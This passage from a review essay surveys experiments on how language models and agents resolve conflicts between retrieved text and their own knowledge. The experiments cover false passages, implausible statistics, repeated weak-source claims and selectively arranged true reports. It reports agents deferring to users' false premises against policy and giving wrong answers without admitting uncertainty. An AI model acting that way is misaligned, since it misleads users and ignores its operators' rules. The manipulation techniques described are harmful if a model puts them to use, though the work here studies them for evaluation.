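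*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a similar pattern in newer models. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 PopQA questions and used the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject to estimate how well the models knew the fact. When a one-sentence false claim came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The subject's popularity made almost no difference for four of the five models. When the model had already given its own answer in the conversation, adoption fell to 85.1% and 84.0% respectively, and popularity mattered for all five models. It mattered most for Llama 4 Maverick, which adopted the false claim for 84.6% of the obscure subjects but 53.8% of the famous ones.

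However, the two conditions differed in more than the visible answer. The prompt in the second also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain some of the extra resistance. Some of the first answers about obscure films were probably guesses, which a model should give up readily, but the study did not sample answers repeatedly to identify them.

Popularity is also only a proxy for confidence, and different proxies give different results. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues in which semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, had essentially no correlation with resistance to the context (r = 0.003). In the same study, popularity correlated weakly with resistance, and the changeability of the fact correlated more strongly. In his own data, which consist mostly of stable facts such as who directed a film,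 popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not.

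## When contrary text overturns a known answer

Early experiments on knowledge conflict seemed to contradict one another. In 2021, models often ignored passages that clashed with what they had learned, but by 2023 they accepted almost any passage, even a false one. Much of the difference comes from how the experimenters produced the false passages. These models are now old, but researchers still use the experimental designs, and recent tests of agents raise the same question of what a changed answer means.

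### Changing one name in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Where the answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, their software replaced every mention of it in the passage with another of the same kind. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, it changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

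The model was T5, which they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it answered correctly from the original passage, and summarised its behaviour with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A ratio of 0 means that the model's answers always came from the passage, and 1 means that they always came from its memory. The ratio excludes answers that matched neither, and T5 gave many of them. When an altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", T5 answered "the oiled bird".

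After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it kept the original up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues regarded keeping the original answer as a fault, because a system that looks things up should use what it finds.

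Much of the tendency to keep the known answer came from the extra training. On test questions from Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1% if the answer had also appeared in the training set and 1.5% if it hadn't. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio was also higher when the training passages were less relevant, presumably because a model that often finds no answer in the passage learns to answer without it. Adding altered passages to the training set, the remedy mentioned earlier, cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9%.

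### Writing a whole passage for the false answer

Replacing a name in a text leaves clues to the original. In an example from Xie and colleagues, changing Washington D.C. to London produced a sentence in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., although its instructions were to answer from the evidence. A careful human reader would also suspect an editing error.

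Xie and colleagues took an answer that a model had given from memory, replaced it with a different answer of the same type, and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch with made-up evidence for the replacement. After checking that the passage supported the new answer, they showed it to the model and repeated the question. The model could choose its remembered answer, the new answer or "uncertain".

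One of these passages gives Néma, which is actually a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's website, places the royal palace and the seat of government in Néma, and contains nothing to suggest that the capital is Paris.

Given only two invented passages as evidence, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%. The same models had kept their remembered answers when the researchers only swapped a name, so differences between the models of 2021 and 2023 can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also checked 50 cases in which a model kept its answer despite an invented passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer.

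They attribute the change to coherence, but the passages also differed in other ways. The one about Néma repeats its claim, gives several reasons and cites an official source, while the sentence about London does none of this. By 2026, a single false sentence without such support was nearly always enough to sway Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's tests. This could mean that leftover clues had mattered more than added support, or that newer models follow the context more readily.

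### Evidence on both sides

A search often returns pages that disagree, so Xie and colleagues also gave models passages supporting both the remembered answer and the contrary one. The passage for the remembered answer was usually the background text the model had written earlier. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of these passages.

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
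|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for memory a confirmation bias, but Bayes' theorem predicts some of it. Two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a model that was 98% sure of its answer should still be 98% sure, which would make ChatGPT's 43.0% too low. Even with two passages against one, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds in favour of its answer would fall only from 49 to 1 to about 5 to 1. But GPT-4 answered only about half of all PopQA questions correctly from memory, so such high confidence was often unjustified. Its ratio reached 80% on the most popular subjects, where its memory was probably better. Without a measure of confidence for each question, we can't tell from these figures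 whether the preference was a bias or a sensible use of what the model knew.

The effect of order is harder to defend, because the evidence was the same in either order and a model that was weighing it should have given the same answer. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first, but 82.8% when that passage came last. PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one. GPT-4's rate changed by less than two percentage points.

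Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with about 7.5 million pairs of claims and supporting passages. They altered facts from Wikidata by inserting a false name, adding a future date at which the fact might have changed, or describing a different person with the same name. They then had Llama 3 70B write passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news story. They tested each of twelve models only on questions it answered correctly both with and without a supporting passage.

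The memorisation ratio was below 50% for every model when the contrary passage appeared alone. Su and colleagues report that it rose above 50% for every model when a supporting passage was added, but the figures they quote for Llama 2 70B in that condition are between 3.7% and 9.5%, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. When the contrary passage appeared alone, the ratio was lowest if the passage was about a namesake. This may not be a failure, because a question about George Washington may be about the trombonist if the only text supplied is about him.

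They also concluded that larger models are more susceptible to contrary text. With passages on both sides, the average ratio in the Llama 2 family fell by about 5 percentage points from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, and by another 6 from 13 to 70 billion. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite, but their larger models had memorised more of the training answers, and their altered passages still contained clues to the original. Some of the susceptibility may be a preference for whatever comes last, since the ratio was 56.4% for the 7-billion model and 39.0% for the 70-billion one when the contrary passage came last. The pattern also does not extend to all models, since GPT-4 kept its answers more often than the weaker ChatGPT.

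### Telling a model to trust its memory

If models follow a false passage only because they treat doing so as part of the task, different instructions should stop them. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested this with six models, using questions that each model had already answered correctly. They showed the model a text that contradicted the correct answer and none that supported it.

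When a neutral instruction asked models to combine the information with their own knowledge, few apart from OpenAI's o1 kept their own answer in more than 10% of cases. A second instruction, to use their own knowledge wherever the text conflicted with it, nearly doubled how often models kept their answers. A third also told them to write down what they knew before answering, which raised the rate further. Even then, few models kept their answer more than 60% of the time on scientific and factual questions, though most did on common-sense ones.

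These models knew the answers and had instructions to use them, so neither ignorance nor a rule in favour of the text explains the remaining errors. But the instruction to use memory applied only if the model identified a conflict. The model may have made some errors because it never compared the text with what it knew. Making it write out its knowledge first would help with that and would also put its own answer in the context, which made models more resistant to changing their answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

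### Whether the model believes the text or follows the task

Someone who asks a model what a contract requires wants that contract's terms, not the model's general knowledge of contracts. Similarly, if a model answers "Néma" after reading the passage about France, this may show only that it can follow instructions. A student could give the same answer on a reading test without believing it.

This is a good objection to the early experiments. Longpre and colleagues counted any departure from the passage as an error, and Xie and colleagues told models to answer from the evidence. Results with irrelevant text also support the objection. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage, it gave its remembered answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. The passage contained no rival claim, so ChatGPT was probably treating the task as answering from the text.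 When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o irrelevant documents and the neutral instruction, it answered "unknown" to 50.4% of one set of questions. That fell to 0.5% when they made it write down what it remembered first.

A better way to separate obedience from belief is to change the task while keeping the facts and the text the same. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) did this in *Task Matters* with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and, in a later version, with GPT-5.2. They first found answers that a model gave consistently under several wordings of the question. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. When a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder from an asteroid, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to a dance party.

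Contradictions made little difference in the simplest task, which was to copy the sentence that answered the question. When the models had to answer only from the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their own answer. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When told to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. More strongly worded instructions changed the overall scores but not the order of the three conditions.

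GPT-5.2 did not reliably follow instructions to answer from the passage in one task and from memory in the other. Its memory affected its answers in the first task, and the passage affected them in the second. However, the questions came from collections in which more than one answer is defensible. A plausible passage could therefore have given the model a good reason to change its answer, and the score would have counted the change as an error.

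In two other tasks, the right response was to report both answers. One asked the model to combine its own knowledge with a contrary passage, and the other supplied two conflicting passages without telling it which to prefer. On the second task, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contrary passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. A user who gets both answers can see that there is a dispute. A test that allows only one answer can't show whether the model noticed the conflict.

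The same problem affects models that grade other models' answers. Sun and colleagues describe a model that faithfully summarised a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o was asked only to judge whether the summary matched the reference answer, which was that toothache can be treated at home. It marked the summary wrong because it correctly recognised that the advice was dangerous.

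A model that adopts a false answer from a text is being obedient if the task limits it to the text and it returns to its own answer once that limit is lifted. A tester could check this by asking afterwards which city to fly to for a meeting with the French government. If the model answered "Paris" rather than "Néma", the text's false answer, it would have kept the reading exercise separate from what it believed. If a model adopts the claim even when told to answer from memory, that is better evidence that it believes the claim, or at least that it cannot keep the text separate from its own beliefs.

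### Agents that find contradictions while working

An AI agent uses tools such as web search over many steps, and its instructions rarely limit it to one text. It is meant to get the right answer or do a job safely, so it has less excuse for repeating a false claim. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun and colleagues tested five combinations of a language model and the program that runs it as an agent.

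One experiment gave agents a question with two passages that either agreed on the right answer or contradicted each other. GPT-5, running in a program called OpenHands, answered 58.4% of questions correctly when the passages agreed and 3.2% when they conflicted. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.5%. These drops are suspiciously large, because picking a passage at random should give about 50% accuracy if one of the two contains the right answer. GPT-5 also missed over 40% of the questions when both passages gave the right answer, which suggests that the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable replies. It may also have rejected replies that reported both sides.

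Another experiment used research questions on which the model had been confident but wrong before it could search, so a correct final answer meant that the agent had overcome a false belief. On BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, answered 55.2% of such questions correctly, GPT-5 29.4% and Qwen3.5-27B 6.7%. An agent could also fail because it never found the evidence, so these figures reflect skill at searching as well as willingness to accept correction.

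Sun and colleagues then had GPT-5 check the record of each run for signs that the agent had noticed a conflict while working and, if its final answer was wrong, for any admission of uncertainty in that answer. Claude Code scored 90.0 out of 100 for noticing conflicts on BrowseComp (an F1 score, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms), yet its wrong answers often admitted no uncertainty. Across agents and question sets, the fitted rate of such admissions fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high. The rate at which agents followed up a conflict with a new tool call fell in a similar way, but this measure counted any run with an exactly repeated call as a failure, and such repeats are more likely in a long search.

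Agents could give warnings when Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On the MoNaCo question set, GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in 60.7% of its wrong answers with the instruction, up from 1.6% without it, but its accuracy score fell from 30.1 to 23.2. The extra warnings would help a user decide which answers to check, but more of the answers would be wrong.

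*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle contradictions that could lead them to take a wrong action. In 238 tasks of three kinds, a simulated user talked to an agent that had tools and a written policy. In the first kind, the user stated a false fact, and the policy required the agent to correct it before using a tool. In the second, set in retail, the user gave an email address that matched an account and a name that didn't, and the agent had to question the mismatch before revealing anything. In the third, the agent was a personal assistant, and the user wanted to use an expired contact detail although the records also contained a current one. The table gives success rates after human checking.

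| Model | False fact | Retail identity | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.7% | 19.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38.0% | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
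| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |

Only the false-fact tasks set a user's testimony against the model's parametric knowledge, since the conflicts in the other two kinds of task are within the context. Gemini 3 Flash scored best on the personal-assistant tasks and worst on false facts, so a model that compares records well evidently won't always use what it knows to challenge a user.

In one false-fact task, the user asked for the import tariff on sushi based on its country of origin, which he believed was Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea without comment. The example is imperfect because tariffs depend on where goods are made, not where a dish was invented. On 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with 7 correct. Lyu and colleagues found that agents began to reason correctly once the simulated user sounded less sure, which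 suggests that they had known the right answer. But the researchers didn't ask the models for these facts beforehand, so some failures may reflect ignorance. They also ran each task only once. Every task contained a conflict, so an agent that challenged every user would have done well.

In the false-fact tasks, the policy required agents to correct false premises, so they weren't just obeying instructions when they went along with the user. They may have believed him, or they may have deferred to him despite the policy. An agent can act against what it believes. In one personal-assistant task, GPT-5.1 correctly inferred that a phone number had expired but used it anyway when the user insisted. It may never have believed that the number worked.

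## Plausibility, detail and the appearance of rigour

A false claim can be nearly right or absurd, and it can come with no support or with references, statistics and an explanation of how someone reached it. To find out which of these properties affects a model, a tester writes versions of a message that differ in one property and keeps the question, the source and the rest of the text the same.

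Isolating the effect of one property is hard because changing it tends to change others. Adding a reference, for example, also makes a message longer. Researchers therefore compare the edit with a harmless one, or change as little as possible, sometimes just two digits. They also need to consider whether a model should respond to the property at all, since a detail that is as common in false messages as in true ones is not evidence that a message is true.

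### From near misses to absurd values

In the ClashEval experiments of 2024, Wu and colleagues varied how wrong a document was. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from news stories by factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifted years by up to a century. They altered names to three degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The further the altered value was from the original, the less often models adopted it.

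GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The answer key gave 30 mg. When a document gave a different figure, GPT-4o accepted it if it was 30 or 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg if it was 3, 12 or 300 mg. A slightly wrong figure can therefore do more harm than a very wrong one, because the model is more likely to repeat it. Distance from the model's own answer doesn't fully explain these choices, since 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is.

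Distance from the answer key is also an imperfect measure of plausibility. For the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, the key gave an Olympic record of 49.45 seconds, evidently with the minutes missing, which would require an average speed of over 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a value ten times larger, just over eight minutes. The test counted this as an extreme error, although it was closer to a possible time than the key's own figure.

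Models differed a lot in how well they chose between their own answer and the document's. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling right documents from wrong ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general. These models are old, but in the *Task Matters* experiments GPT-5.2 also resisted absurd passages more than plausible ones when told to answer from memory.

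### Relevance and signs of quality

ClashEval's questions had known answers, but people also ask models about disputed matters, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what sways a model when web pages disagree on such questions. They collected pages through Google, extracted the most relevant passage from each, and required a model to answer using only one passage for "yes" and one for "no".

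Wan and colleagues paired each passage with at least five passages supporting the opposite answer and showed the model each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. They then had another model edit the "yes" passages and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

Adding information or scientific references to a passage, or rewriting it in a more objective or technical style, made no difference or lowered its win rate compared with the control. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially, including one that only added an opening line stating which question the text was about.

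Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and ignore signs of quality that people value. But some of this behaviour is reasonable. One of the relevance edits added a sentence that made the passage's position obvious, and a model given only two passages should prefer the one that clearly answers the question. A language model added the references when it rewrote the passages, so ignoring them was reasonable if nobody could check them.

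*MILLSTONE*, a 2025 study by Triedman and Shmatikov, makes the separate criticism that the questions weren't neutrally worded. Models tend to agree with a view that a question implies, so the wording could affect which passage they favour. This is a smaller problem for the editing results, which compare the same question before and after an edit. Using neutral wording, Triedman and Shmatikov found that arguments written by people changed the positions of all nine models they tested on many of 107 disputed issues. They also cite work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations to a text raised its rank in AI-powered search, so signs of quality do matter in some settings.

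Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how convincing a passage was. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates. A model's stated assessment of a text may therefore be a poor guide to how the model uses it.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, wrote pairs of supporting texts for science questions. The texts in each pair differed in detail, source, recency, or whether the finding came from an experiment or from somebody's observation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when given the stronger text, but their accuracy didn't always improve. Both texts contained the right answer, so the test can't show whether the same features would make a false answer more convincing.

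In another test, the supporting text gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. This text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 200 science questions from 73% to 88%, compared with 91.5% for a proper explanation. GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.90, whereas a proper explanation raised it to 0.99. A tester who recorded only answers would have missed that GPT-4o used the guess without becoming more confident.

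### One analyst against three other sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran a much larger test of whether models respond to real rigour or only to its appearance. They put an AI assistant in a workplace chat where four sources gave different figures. In a thread at a venture capital firm, a senior partner, the firm's own analyst, a bank and a customer of a company called Aurex each estimated the share of customers that Aurex retains. The assistant then had to give a single number.

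Aurex is fictional, so the model had no memory of the right answer. It could judge the analyst's figure only by comparing it with the others and by checking whether the message made sense. The researchers wrote six versions of the analyst's message.

| Presentation | What the analyst says about the 49% figure |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It came from a model of customer losses |
| Suitable method | The model used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for testing several customer groups |
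| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46–52% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97–49.03% and p = 0.0000001 |
| Misplaced jargon | The result was "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Misplaced jargon with a statistic | The same, with R² = 0.89 |

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate could vary by chance. With 2,400 accounts and 49% retention, the usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400), or about 2 percentage points either way. The analyst claimed a margin of 0.03 points, which would require more than ten million accounts. The valid and impossible versions describe the same method, so only the statistics can explain a difference between them.

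The researchers built similar threads about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. They also varied whether the other sources agreed with the analyst. This gave 2,304 versions of each thread, and they ran each version 20 times per model. The six main models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

### Measuring the analyst's influence

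To compare threads that use different units, Pradhan and Goley defined a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's answer − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model gave the other sources' average, and 1 means it gave the analyst's figure. In one thread, the others averaged about 82%, the analyst said 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52–55%. Using the midpoint of that range, 53.5%, the index is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.86, so the model moved most of the way to the analyst's figure.

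A high index isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the true retention rate of an invented company, and an analyst with data on 2,400 accounts may deserve more weight than a partner's impression. The useful comparison is between two versions of the analyst's message.

When only the analyst disagreed, replacing the bare claim with a suitable method and valid statistics raised the index by 0.45 on average. The increase ranged from 0.24 for Qwen3 32B to 0.67 for OLMo 3.1. Misplaced jargon had little effect, even with a statistic attached.

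Pradhan and Goley started from the version with a suitable method and no statistics, and measured how much adding valid or impossible statistics raised the index. Impossible statistics raised it about 74% as much as valid ones did. By Pradhan and Goley's standard, a rational reader would give the version with impossible statistics no more credit than the version without statistics.

The index could also rise because a precise number in the context pulls the model's estimate towards it, whether or not the model trusts the source. To check this, the researchers asked models to name the most credible source without making an estimate. With impossible statistics, the six models named the analyst between 76% and 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the bare claim. The models evidently treated the analyst as more credible, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

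### Finding the flaw when asked to look

The models might not have known that the statistics were impossible, so Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message by itself and asked them to review it for statistical problems. Because all six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, the researchers counted only replies that another model judged to have identified the specific flaw.

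The flaw was different in each field. In the advertising thread, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. The experiment covered 14 regions, which can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, so a test that compares the real split with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease thread, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical cases, although measurement error in both should keep it below about 0.75.

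The table shows how often each model found each flaw in isolation, and its index in the threads where the analyst was the only dissenter.

| Model | Found the interval flaw | Found the p-value flaw | Found the correlation flaw | Index, valid statistics | Index, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
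| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97% | 0% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Every model could find the interval flaw, and all but GPT-5.4 usually found the correlation flaw. The models rarely found the p-value flaw, so its influence in the advertising thread mostly reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to use it.

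It's also debatable whether that p-value is impossible, because the analyst's message didn't say which test produced it, and the limit of 0.0003 applies only to tests that compare possible splits. In one version, the analyst estimated a return of 4.2 times spending, with an interval from 3.1 to 5.3. By the usual approximation, testing this estimate against breaking even gives a p-value even smaller than 0.00003. A model may therefore have had good reason not to object.

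The results behind the overall figure of 74% varied by field. Pradhan and Goley also measured how far the model's answer moved when each source switched between a high and a low estimate, and calculated the analyst's share of the total movement. If all four sources had equal influence, that share would be 25%. In the retention thread, the analyst's share for Claude Opus 4.5 was 60% with a suitable method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. The corresponding shares were 44%, 66% and 44% for Sonnet 4.5, and 45%, 62% and 46% for GPT-5.4.

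On this measure, these three models gave the impossible interval almost no credit in the field where the flaw was easiest to see. The shares are averages that include threads where other sources agreed with the analyst, so they aren't directly comparable with the index. In the other two fields, all six models gave the analyst at least as large a share when the statistics were impossible as when they were valid.

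Even in the retention thread, the models were arguably too lenient. An analyst who reports an impossible interval has made a serious mistake or invented the number. Either one should reduce the models' trust in the rest of the message, including its description of the method. Instead, the three models treated the analyst much as if the message had included no statistics.

### Questioning a statistic and using it anyway

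Five of the models produced readable reasoning before they answered, and Pradhan and Goley had another model check whether that reasoning questioned the impossible statistic. In the retention thread, the share of traces that questioned it ranged from 12% for OLMo to 29% for Sonnet. In the other two fields, the share was no more than about 6% for any model.

Models that did question the statistic often endorsed the analyst anyway. In the retention thread, this happened in 48% to 77% of the traces containing a doubt. In the example with an index of 0.86, Sonnet noted that the interval was suspiciously tight, then decided to give the analyst significant weight. In a disease thread, Opus 4.5 suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, where a statistical model fits its own data too closely. It then cited the same correlation as a strength and gave an answer with an index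 of 0.74.

The rates of questioning are approximate. When one of the researchers labelled 100 traces by hand, he found 11 cases of questioning that the judging model had missed and disagreed with 8 that it had reported. A model's written reasoning may also not fully show how it reached its answer. But turning off the reasoning in the four models that allowed it left the main pattern unchanged.

Unlike the chat, Pradhan and Goley's review task told the model to look for problems and removed the other sources. Either difference could have helped the model find the flaw. Telling models within the chat to check statistics made some of them trust impossible statistics less, but those models also trusted valid ones less. The researchers also examined the internals of two of the models to look for the cause.

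### Why signs of quality mattered in one study and not the other

Wan and colleagues found that references and a technical style didn't make a passage more convincing to models, while Pradhan and Goley found that a description of a method made an analyst much more convincing. The models they tested were about two years apart, but the studies also differed in other ways that could matter more.

A few technical details would stand out more in the chat, where only the analyst explained a method in any depth and the other sources gave a number and a brief attribution. In Wan and colleagues' study, two full web passages competed, and both usually had plenty of detail already. That study also recorded yes-or-no answers, so a model that became slightly more inclined towards "yes" might still answer "no", whereas the retention estimate in the chat could move by a single percentage point.

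The two studies also gave different instructions. Wan and colleagues told the model to answer only from the passages, which might encourage it to look for the one with the clearest answer. Pradhan and Goley asked the model for its best estimate of a true value and an explanation of how it weighted its sources, which encourages it to judge their quality.

The two studies may also agree more than they appear to. Rewriting a passage in technical language did not help it, and misplaced jargon hardly helped the analyst. A suitable method shows how the analyst got the figure and fits the question, so models may have treated it partly as a sign of relevance. This would explain why they gave it weight but gave little to jargon from an unrelated kind of analysis. Neither study tested this explanation, and separating it from the effects of newer models and different instructions would require running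 both designs on the same models.

### True reports that suggest an unsupported conclusion

A model could in principle find an impossible interval by checking a single message alone. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied a case where checking each message wouldn't help, because every report was true. Somebody had selected and arranged the reports to suggest a conclusion they did not establish.

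Suppose several reports mention hostages in a café and another says that 13 people are there. A reader who combines them might mistakenly conclude that all 13 are hostages, although no report says so.

Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,090 rumours about six real news events. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the suggested rumour more than 65% of the time. Groups of five agents that decided by vote still accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours. When another model reviewed the original reports and the five agents' conclusions, it accepted between 58% and 70%. All the agents had read the same reports, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

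A rumour in this dataset is not necessarily false, so these rates measure how often models accepted a claim without enough support, not how often they were wrong. Some models may also have remembered the events from training. A model can't avoid the problem by refusing to combine reports, because many correct conclusions depend on combining them. In invented scenarios where the reports did establish the conclusion, the three models tested accepted it at least 96% of the time. To tell supported conclusions from unsupported ones, a model has to check both whether each report is true and whether the reports establish the connection between them.

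## How the named source changes what a model accepts

A tester can measure the effect of a source's name by keeping a claim's wording the same and changing only its attribution. Vasilyeva and colleagues did this with people's ratings of medical claims. If a model accepts a date of birth more often when it is attributed to a civil registry than to a stranger, the name must be responsible. Whether the model should respond to the name depends on what the name indicates about the claim.

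### Invented agencies, newspapers and strangers

Schuster and colleagues invented their sources as well as their facts. A real newspaper's name would evoke whatever a model had learned about the paper's politics and readers, so they filled templates such as "The ___ Herald" with fictional places. They named government agencies the same way and matched them to the subject, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" for facts about a person. Social media users had random names like @GrantedMortal7505, and individuals had common American first and last names.

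They attached these names to 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables and measured how much each answer's probability changed. The 13 open-weight models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

All 13 models preferred a table with any of the four kinds of source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, each model's preferences formed a consistent ranking, and the rankings were similar across models (Kendall's W was 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by named people and social media users.

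This ranking held when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels. When they removed every mention of sources from the instructions and left the unsourced table unlabelled, naming a source made less difference, and naming an individual no longer had a consistent effect. The preference for sourced information therefore depended partly on a prompt that drew attention to sources.

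Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so it wasn't just a preference for big numbers. Personal traits mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

When two unsourced tables disagree, the best answer is that nobody can tell which is right. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, only Qwen 2.5 32B gave it a probability above 50%, and eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10%. Naming the sources lowered this probability from 59% to 46% for Qwen 2.5 32B but raised it from 46% to 56% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Adding the option did not change the order in which 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources.

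### Repeating a claim from a weak source

The ranking no longer held when a weak source's table appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from two social media users. All 13 models now preferred the users' answer, and the average preference moved by 33.9 percentage points.

The models were responding mostly to the repeated text, and hardly at all to how many sources supported it. Giving weight to a second source could be sensible, because two strangers who independently give the same date of birth are unlikely to have guessed it, but two further tests count against this explanation. When the researchers put both usernames above a single table, there were still two witnesses, but the average preference moved by only 6.2 points and the models still sided with the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, there was no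 second witness, yet the preference moved by 30.0 points and every model sided with the user.

People show a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to them the second time they encounter it. The models still gave the source some weight, since repetition had an even larger effect when neither table named one. Instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but only the largest Llama of the 13 models returned to its original ranking. Further training of a small model worked better.

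Repetition is easy to produce on the web. Schuster and colleagues cite a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, about a Moscow-based network whose propaganda had reached Western AI tools. A model whose search returns several copies of one false story is in much the same situation as a model given the duplicated tables.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

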